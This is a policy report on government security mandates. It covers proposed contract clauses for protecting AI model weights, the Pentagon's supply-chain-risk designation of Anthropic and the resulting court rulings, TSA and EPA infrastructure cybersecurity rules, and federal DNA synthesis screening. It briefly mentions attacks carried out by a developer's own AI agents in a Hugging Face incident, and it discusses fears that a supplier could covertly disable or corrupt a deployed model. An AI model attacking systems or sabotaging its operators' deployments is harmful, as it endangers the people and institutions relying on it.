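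A company that lies about its security to get paid may owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. The defense contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and it paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025.

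### What a clause on model weights could demand

Current security terms in federal contracts protect the government's information rather than the seller's. FedRAMP covers the systems that process federal data, so a copy of the model weights on those systems is protected too. The developer's training cluster and its researchers' computers are outside the program. A thief would target the copy that was easiest to reach, so a useful clause would have to cover every copy.

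The clause could borrow its structure from the defense program. A developer that sold a model to the government would have to:

- keep every copy of that model's weights on systems that meet a named standard, such as one of RAND's security levels;
- limit which employees can copy the weights, and log each time one does;
- report any theft or tampering within 72 hours;
- pay an accredited assessor to check all this, and have an executive affirm it every year.

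The government would have to choose a security level that developers can meet. RAND judged that its top level was not yet possible, so agencies would have nobody to buy from if a contract clause required it. The clause would also need an exception for open models, because published weights cannot be kept secret.

Developers could try to limit the clause's reach by selling the government a separate product. Anthropic already offers dedicated models, called Claude Gov, to national security users. It could secure those weights tightly and leave a commercial model of similar ability under weaker protection. Officials could extend the clause to any closely related model, on the grounds that someone who steals the commercial version can use it to find weaknesses in the government's. That argument is reasonable for models built from the same weights. If officials extended the clause to everything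 the developer trains, a court might see it as another attempt to run contractors' businesses.

A large developer could afford to refuse a federal contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company raised about $81.3 billion, or about 400 times as much, when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

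The government has more leverage than its direct purchases suggest, because many of a developer's private customers are federal contractors. Anthropic estimated that losing all business with agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Developers also have their own reasons to prevent theft. Most would probably accept a standard they could meet within a year or two. They would be more likely to give up federal contracts over terms that slowed their research or, as Anthropic showed, conflicted with their stated purpose.

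### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

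In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use before the model could join a new military AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department by memorandum to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

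Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act against it. The two threats are hard to reconcile because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

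The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that companies doing business with the military could not conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defense. Several agencies cut off access that day.

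The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating. On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because Hegseth had used two statutes and challenges to them go to different courts.

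### The two designation statutes

Congress wrote the older provision, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that foreign suppliers might tamper with military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can also use it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the military services' departments | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
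| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| What it covers | National security systems and technology bought for them | Information technology more generally |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
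| Warning to the company | None | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can delay in an urgent case |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |

Under both provisions, officials must first consult others in the agency or get a recommendation from them, and must notify Congress. The Pentagon's rules for section 3252 also require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. An agency can exclude a company from its own contracts and subcontracts, but neither section lets it forbid contractors to deal with that company on unrelated private work. Hegseth had announced such a ban.

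### The rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that Anthropic's conduct did not make it a supply-chain risk under section 3252. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors and had no record of considering less intrusive measures.

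Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government dropped that argument and said that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, although the Pentagon already tests each new version before using it.

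Lin held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She refused to give officials the leeway they get as customers, because a customer can stop buying from a supplier but cannot order other companies to boycott it. She also found that Anthropic would win even if officials had that leeway. But she rejected Anthropic's claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. She ruled that the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

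The case under section 4713 had the opposite result. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

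The majority's argument depended on the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating its design, whatever the company's motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority resolved ambiguity in the government's favor because of national security. The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused some questions from researchers at another agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought section 4713 required malicious intent.

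Anthropic received no notice before the designation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority treated this as a harmless error and cited the start of a war with Iran within days of the dispute as a reason for urgency. The military nevertheless used Claude in that war, according to CNBC reporting carried by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

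The different wording of the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about speech. The Washington judges found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). They reviewed only the section 4713 designation, while Lin also considered Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts. Still, Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. That is strong evidence for Lin's view, particularly since the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years.

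The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about depending on a supplier that limits how it fights. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that uncertainty by changing suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

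OpenAI's terms make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. OpenAI said in July that its defense contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its limits may differ in detail from Anthropic's, and Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted much of what it had called a security risk in Anthropic's case.

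### Where the dispute stands

Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's wider boycott. The section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defense work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had nearly finished moving classified work off Claude.

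Mondaq says contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a defense contracting officer tells them to in writing. It is less clear whether such an instruction would cover a contractor's ordinary office use of Claude, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer to vary by case.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks this one probably will, because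 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which are broader than the two uses Lin found Anthropic had insisted on prohibiting.

### How fast buying power works, and in which direction

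The dispute shows how quickly the government can put a company under pressure. Agencies dropped Claude within hours of a social media post. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic kept its last two restrictions, but the pressure gave every other developer a reason to avoid a similar dispute.

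Ordinary security rules can take years to reach federal contracts. The Pentagon announced its security certification program in 2019, and it took six years to reach contracts, partly because of public comment and the need to build a system of outside assessors that could treat thousands of companies alike. A president could add a clause on protecting model weights to individual AI contracts much sooner, since only a few companies sell frontier models. But negotiating with each developer separately would make it easier to favor one or punish another.

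The government's interests as a customer may also conflict with its interest in safe AI. A military buyer wants a secure model, but also one that refuses as few requests as possible. Hegseth's January memorandum removed safeguards by setting a standard for every AI contract. Procurement law did little to prevent this, because a restriction that hinders a buyer can look inefficient. A later president could reverse the memorandum as easily as Hegseth issued it.

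The September ruling makes the government's buying power a greater risk to its suppliers. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, any developer could become a supply-chain risk if an agency objected to a refusal. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and says it adds to contractors' uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection could now be a supply-chain risk too.

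Section 4713 could still serve the purpose Congress wrote it for. If a developer's defenses were so poor that a foreign intelligence service could alter its weights before delivery, an agency could exclude the model under either court's reasoning, because the intruder would be hostile. The agency could explain what was wrong, give the developer 30 days to respond, and lift the exclusion once the developer had fixed the problem. Anthropic had no comparable way to satisfy the Pentagon, since the government said in court that it would have distrusted the company's future models even if Anthropic had accepted its terms.

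## Pipelines and water systems: two attempts to make voluntary cybersecurity standards mandatory

Contract terms affect only companies that sell to the government or its contractors. Agencies have also tried to set security standards for whole industries, using statutes that Congress wrote before cyberattacks on infrastructure were a major concern. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) succeeded with pipelines in 2021. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to do the same for water systems in 2023 and had to give up within eight months. Before these attempts, both industries could largely ignore federal advice on cybersecurity, as AI developers still can.

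### The failed bill and the voluntary framework

In 2012 the Obama administration backed a Senate bill to protect critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids, pipelines and water supplies whose failure would seriously harm the country. An early version would have let the government require the most important operators to meet security standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and many Republicans objected, and the sponsors replaced the requirements with incentives for companies that volunteered. The bill still failed, getting 52 votes in August and 51 in November when it needed 60 to end debate.

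On 12 February 2013, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a cybersecurity framework with industry's help. NIST, which does not regulate private companies, published the framework exactly a year later. It sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A company using the framework compares its current practices with the ones it wants, then works on the gaps. The framework imposed no duty on private companies. Similarly, the government's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only institutions with federal research money.

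The order also directed agencies that already regulated infrastructure to report whether they had clear authority to require the framework's practices. It gave them no new authority, so an agency that wanted to make the practices mandatory had to rely on its existing statutes.

TSA continued to rely on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. Its staff visited about 21 companies a year and went through a 150-question workbook with each. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that TSA did not track whether companies adopted the guidelines, and that critics called the approach unenforceable and uneven. Congress had authorized binding rules on pipeline security in 2007, but TSA had never issued any.

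### The pipeline directives

In early May 2021, the criminal group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week to protect the systems that control the flow of fuel, and drivers on the East Coast lined up for gasoline.

TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May, less than three weeks later. Congress had created the agency after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and made it responsible for the security of every kind of transportation. Under 49 U.S.C. 114(l), TSA can issue a directive without public comment or a cost-benefit analysis if its administrator decides that it "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". A board of executive branch officials, including the secretary of homeland security and the attorney general, must ratify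 the directive within 90 days or it lapses.

The first directive applied to operators whose systems TSA considered critical. They had to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 12 hours, later extended to 24. They also had to compare their defenses with TSA's voluntary guidelines and identify how they would close the gaps.

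A second, stricter directive on 19 July required operators to adopt specific defenses against ransomware, review the design of their networks and write a plan for responding to an attack. TSA announced the directive without releasing its text, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Urgently needed cybersecurity measures ordered for pipelines* (2021).

Pipeline companies complained that the second directive was too rigid for the varied equipment they use. Railroads were about to receive directives of their own, and their trade association told a House committee in November 2021 that TSA had never answered a detailed proposal the association had submitted that summer (Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*). When the rail directives came out in December, the association said TSA had addressed some of its most significant concerns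 (FreightWaves' *TSA directs freight railroads to bolster cybersecurity, report incidents*).

In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second pipeline directive around outcomes. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) explains that the original requirements had limited operators' ability to adapt them or to try new methods. Under the new version, an operator must:

- separate its office network from the systems that run the pipeline, so that either can keep working safely if hackers get into the other;
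- keep unauthorized people out of critical systems;
- monitor those systems continuously for threats;
- install security updates promptly, starting with the greatest risks.

Each operator chooses its own methods and describes them in a plan. TSA must approve the plan and then inspects the operator against it. This avoids the problem that defeated the FTC's order against LabMD, because the operator and TSA have agreed in writing on what counts as adequate security.

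TSA (2026) reports that companies often had to revise and resubmit their first plans because they were confused about the requirements and how much detail to give. By January 2026, all of the roughly 100 covered operators, which carry 85% of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids, had approved plans. TSA estimates that keeping the plans and records up to date takes each operator about 800 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. That estimate excludes the cost of the defenses themselves. The figures show that companies complied, but not that attacks became less frequent or less damaging.

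### The permanent rule

TSA has kept the requirements in force by renewing them. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 20 directives on pipeline and rail cybersecurity since 2021, most of which revised or extended earlier ones. Repeated renewal is an awkward use of a power to act "immediately", and an operator that sued today could argue that TSA has had years to take public comments. That argument would have sounded weak in May 2021.

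TSA proposed a permanent rule on 7 November 2024. It would cover about 293 companies and transit agencies, including 115 pipeline operators, and cost about $2.2 billion over ten years. Bus companies would only have to report incidents, while the others would need approved security programs. A TSA official said that industry's worries about how the government handles sensitive information helped shape the proposal (Livesay 2024, *TSA official*).

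The comment period closed in February 2025, but TSA had not finalized the rule by late June 2026. The Congressional Research Service warned that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay or narrow the rule. For now, the requirements continue only if each administration renews them.

### The water memorandum

The White House wanted other agencies to follow TSA's example. In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, it criticized the lack of mandates and called for using existing powers before asking Congress for new ones. The law firm Wiley's *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy* notes that the White House cited the EPA's new requirements for water systems as an example.

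Most states enforce federal drinking-water law on the EPA's behalf. Their inspectors periodically carry out a "sanitary survey", which covers a water system's source, equipment and operation. On 3 March 2023 the EPA told states in a memorandum that these surveys, or an equivalent state program, had to include the cybersecurity of the computers that run pumps and treatment. If a state found a significant weakness, it had to make the utility fix it.

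The EPA called the memorandum an interpretation of its existing rules, which an agency can issue without taking public comment. The EPA's reading was plausible, because a networked pump controller is equipment. But states and utilities had run these surveys for decades without treating cybersecurity as a required part.

In April, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to throw out the memorandum. Iowa's attorney general said the memorandum would raise water bills in small towns, according to ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023). According to Stephanie Kozol's summary of their brief, the states argued that the EPA had changed the survey criteria through a memorandum, had not admitted to changing its policy, and had ignored Congress's decision to limit cybersecurity duties to larger systems. The last argument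 refers to a 2018 law that requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including cyber risks, and certify to the EPA that they have done so.

Two utility associations, AWWA and NRWA (2023), joined the case. They objected that the public had no chance to comment and that many states lacked the resources or legal procedures to do the work. They also feared that survey reports would become public and show hackers a system's weaknesses. TSA had avoided this problem by treating pipeline operators' plans as protected security information.

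On 12 July the court suspended the memorandum while it considered the case. The EPA withdrew it in October. *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023), the notice to states, gave the litigation as the reason. The court never decided whether the memorandum was lawful.

### Why one attempt worked

| | Pipelines, 2021 | Water systems, 2023 | Frontier AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
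| Statute's wording | Immediate directives to protect transportation security | Surveys of equipment and operation, with no mention of cybersecurity | No statute on the security of AI models |
| Existing regulator | TSA, which can give operators orders | EPA, which works through the states | None for the industry |
| Recent emergency | Colonial Pipeline attack | None that cut off a major supply | Attack on Hugging Face |
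| Willingness to sue | Operators complained but complied | Three states and two associations sued | Mixed |

The wording of the statutes probably mattered most. TSA had an express power to issue orders quickly, and an attack that stops a pipeline is plainly a matter of transportation security. The EPA had to derive a cybersecurity duty from general language about inspections, after Congress had already addressed cybersecurity in a narrower law. In Justice Jackson's terms, TSA acted with Congress's authorization, while the states could argue that the EPA was acting against Congress's will.

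The Coast Guard's experience supports this explanation. It regulates ports and ships under a maritime security law that Congress amended in 2018 to address cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity rule took effect in July 2025. Of the three homeland security rules that the Congressional Research Service compared, only the Coast Guard's had become final by June 2026.

Both industries had a federal regulator, but the EPA depended on state governments to carry out its memorandum. The memorandum gave states new work, and a state attorney general has little reason to fear offending the EPA. A pipeline company has more reason to avoid offending the TSA, because it has to deal with the same inspectors every year.

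The Colonial attack made it easy for TSA to justify acting at once, and it would have been embarrassing for a pipeline company to fight security rules in court while drivers remembered the lines at gas stations. An emergency would have helped the EPA less, because its legal problem was what its inspection rules meant. In November 2023, weeks after the EPA withdrew the memorandum, hackers linked to Iran took over equipment at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but the EPA did not reinstate it.

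Pipeline companies refrained from suing partly because they had a weaker case than the water utilities and TSA was willing to rewrite its requirements when they complained. An agency with doubtful statutory authority cannot count on companies to show the same restraint.

### What this means for AI developers

AI developers have no regulator equivalent to TSA, since CAISI cannot order them to protect their model weights. The closest thing to a TSA directive was the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which restricted foreigners' access to the company's models but set no security standard.

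The July attack on Hugging Face was a recent emergency, but the White House responded with a voluntary accord rather than a binding order. More political pressure would have made little difference, since Truman lacked the power to seize steel mills even during the Korean War.

It is hard to predict whether developers would sue over a new mandate. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but did not challenge the export letter, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when officials asked. Developers might accept outcome-based rules like TSA's if the rules also applied to their competitors. But unlike pipelines, they face foreign competition, as American encryption companies did in the 1990s. A lawsuit by a single objector, possibly a customer, would also be enough to test a weak statute.

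### Could critical-infrastructure law fill the gap?

The government counts information technology among 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so large AI developers probably belong to one already. Belonging to a sector creates no general duty to meet a security standard. Executive Order 13636 required the Department of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but it excluded commercial information technology products and consumer services, which include much of what AI developers sell. A president could remove the exclusion with a new order. Listed companies would get warnings and help from the government, but they would still have no legal duty to improve their security.

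Regulators of other sectors could put some pressure on AI developers through their customers. In its 2024 proposal, TSA asked whether new software for critical pipeline and rail systems should have to meet CISA's principles for secure design. If TSA adopted that requirement, a developer would have to meet it to sell a model for use in those systems. TSA could justify checking whether the model was safe to install there, but it would have more trouble justifying rules for the developer's research servers, which have little to do with transportation.

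The most useful existing statute is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under CISA's proposed rule, an estimated 316,000 organizations would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. CISA sent the final rule for White House review on 1 October 2026, and it will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

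The proposed rule covers substantial losses of confidentiality, so it would probably require a large developer to report the theft of its model weights. It fits attacks by a developer's own AI agents less well. In the Hugging Face case, the rule would most clearly have required a report from Hugging Face, if it was large enough to be covered, rather than from OpenAI.

If a company failed to report, CISA could demand information and then issue a subpoena. If the company ignored the subpoena, CISA could refer the matter to the attorney general, and the company could lose federal contracts. But the rule would not require a security plan, so if thieves copied a model's weights, CISA could learn how they did it but could not order the developer to fix the weakness they used.

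## Screening DNA orders through conditions on federal research money

No agency regulates DNA synthesis providers the way TSA regulates pipelines, but many of their customers are scientists with federal grants. Since 2024 the government has used those grants to limit where the scientists can buy DNA. The current policy, NSTM-6, dates from 5 November 2026 and its duties take full effect in October 2027.

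### How a provider screens an order

The provider's software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known genes to find stretches that match a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A match alone is weak evidence of danger, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The Common Mechanism, a free program introduced in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, therefore searches for known sequences of concern, identifies the organism each stretch matches best, and clears genes known to be benign.

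If the software flags an order, a trained employee has to work out what the sequence does and who wants it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed. Screening therefore takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, and a provider that skips it can undercut one that doesn't.

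The provider also checks the customer, which for most orders means confirming a name, an institution and a delivery address. For a flagged order, the provider asks what the research is for and may ask whether the institution's biosafety committee has approved it. The provider then either ships the DNA or refuses the order, and it reports a refused order if something seems wrong.

### The guidelines of 1976

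The government first used research money to control work with DNA in the 1970s. Early that decade, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that they would accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Leading scientists paused certain experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned those precautions into guidelines that sorted experiments by risk, set laboratory safeguards for each level and prohibited a few experiments.

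NIH had no power over laboratories it did not fund, and bills to extend its guidelines to everyone failed in Congress. Most companies followed the guidelines anyway. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on every laboratory within its limits.

Later versions of the guidelines apply to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that receives NIH money for some of it, so a university cannot avoid them by paying for a risky experiment with a private donation. The penalty for violating them is the loss of funding. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approvals.

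### An industry code and federal advice

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces DNA screening in the United States to 2002, when researchers announced that they had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA companies used it voluntarily. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government issue screening guidelines, according to the genomics institute JCVI.

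In 2009, before the government acted, five providers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen every gene order and customer, and to keep records for eight years. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

In October 2010, after receiving 22 individual responses to a draft, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The guidance asked providers to flag an order if the closest known match for any stretch of 200 base pairs was a regulated pathogen or toxin. The consortium's members instead had a person read the full list of matches. HHS acknowledged scientists' criticism of its automatic test but replied that it would be hard to write clear criteria for when a person should step in, according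 to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued for this light approach. It said the government should encourage industry standards instead of binding rules, which take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology advances. The argument's weakness is that a customer turned away by one provider can try another, so voluntary screening works well only if nearly every provider takes part.

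In October 2023 HHS replaced its guidance with a broader but still voluntary version that also covered RNA and single-stranded DNA. HHS (2023) also gave recommendations to makers of benchtop synthesizers and to customers. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), says that anyone who passes on a sequence of concern should confirm that the recipient is legitimate and keep a record of the transfer.

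Outsiders who tested voluntary screening found large gaps. In 2006, journalists at *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 providers shipped DNA that their screening should have stopped. A computer-based study in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The researchers did not show that those designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study came out, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The 2023 result is the most worrying because it measured what providers actually did. Many of them claimed to screen orders, but nobody was responsible for checking how well they did it.

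### The 2024 framework

In her 2019 interview, Gronvall suggested requiring every federally funded researcher to buy from companies that follow the guidelines. Screening would then bring those companies customers instead of just adding to their costs. The framework of 29 April 2024 made buying from such companies a condition of federal money for life sciences research, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

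From 26 April 2025, agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy were to require grantees to buy DNA and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that had attested to following the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025). Researchers could comply by finding the company's statement on its website. For example, Twist Bioscience's *Regulatory and Quality Information* says in one sentence that the company "adheres to all requirements" of the framework. Companies had to renew their statements every year and give notice within 72 hours if they stopped complying.

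The framework had no outside check on whether these statements were true. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this reliance on companies' word in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). AI developers' voluntary commitments have the same weakness.

### Executive Order 14292 and the missed deadline

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the buying condition took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order is best known for restricting gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. It also gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and called for penalties and verifiable screening.

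The office missed its deadline of 3 August 2025 by 15 months. Meanwhile, laboratories and providers had to plan around a framework that the government had promised to change. ARI warned in July 2025 that "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken companies' reasons to invest in screening, and asked Congress to put the requirement into law.

The 2024 framework's own timetable remained in place, and its definition of a sequence of concern was due to widen on 13 October 2026. Until then, Rutgers University told its researchers, the term mostly covered sequences whose best match was a regulated organism or toxin. The wider definition would add sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if the organism was not on a government list.

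This change made sense because a gene can be dangerous whatever organism it comes from, but it was hard to apply. A provider can look up whether an organism is on a list, but deciding what a gene does takes expert judgment, and two careful providers may disagree. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised to provide before the deadline. NSTM-6 replaced the framework 23 days after the new definition was due to take effect.

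### What NSTM-6 requires

Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The table compares NSTM-6's terms with those of the 2024 framework. Its description of NSTM-6 comes from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

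| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers | Companies that attest to their own compliance | Certified Adherent Suppliers |
| Length screened | Every stretch of 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice, using NIST standards where available | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Sequences of concern | A written definition that suppliers apply themselves | A list and algorithm that NIST maintains |
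| Customer checks | Required | Required, to standards that NIST will write |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |
| Records | Required | Required for at least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Makers check customers, with sequence screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |
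| Penalties | No special penalties | Liability for false claims, loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The biggest change is that NIST will verify screening by red-teaming screeners and suppliers, which could catch the kind of failure that the 2023 test exposed. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

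The new reporting rule also removes a conflict of interest. A supplier that reports a good customer to the FBI may lose that customer, so it has a reason to give the customer the benefit of the doubt. Under NSTM-6, the screener reports the flagged order directly to the FBI. As a result, the FBI will probably receive many more reports about harmless research. NIST still has to set the timelines and procedures for reporting.

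The 50-nucleotide threshold was already due under the 2024 framework. Shorter stretches of DNA are more likely to match something dangerous by chance, so the lower threshold will produce more false alarms and more work for the employees who review them. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but thought a determined person could still get around a length limit. He also found some of the policy's key wording vague.

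Members of the industry consortium have promised since 2009 to keep records for at least eight years, so the eight-year minimum will change little for them. The records let investigators trace an order long after delivery.

Benchtop synthesizers need a different approach because no supplier sees the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies* lists what the 2024 framework asked of the machines' makers, including customer checks, records and cybersecurity. Under NSTM-6, the machine itself must get permission from a verified screener before each job. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. But Gronvall pointed out that these rules cover only new machines. The policy encourages but does not require makers to buy back or exchange older ones, so laboratories can keep using machines that lack this control.

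The duties take effect in stages over 340 days, ending around 11 October 2027. NIST has to write its standards before it can verify a screener, and suppliers need a verified screener before they can become certified. If NIST is late, laboratories may have few certified suppliers when the deadline arrives, and agencies would have to extend it or let research stall.

### What a false certification could cost

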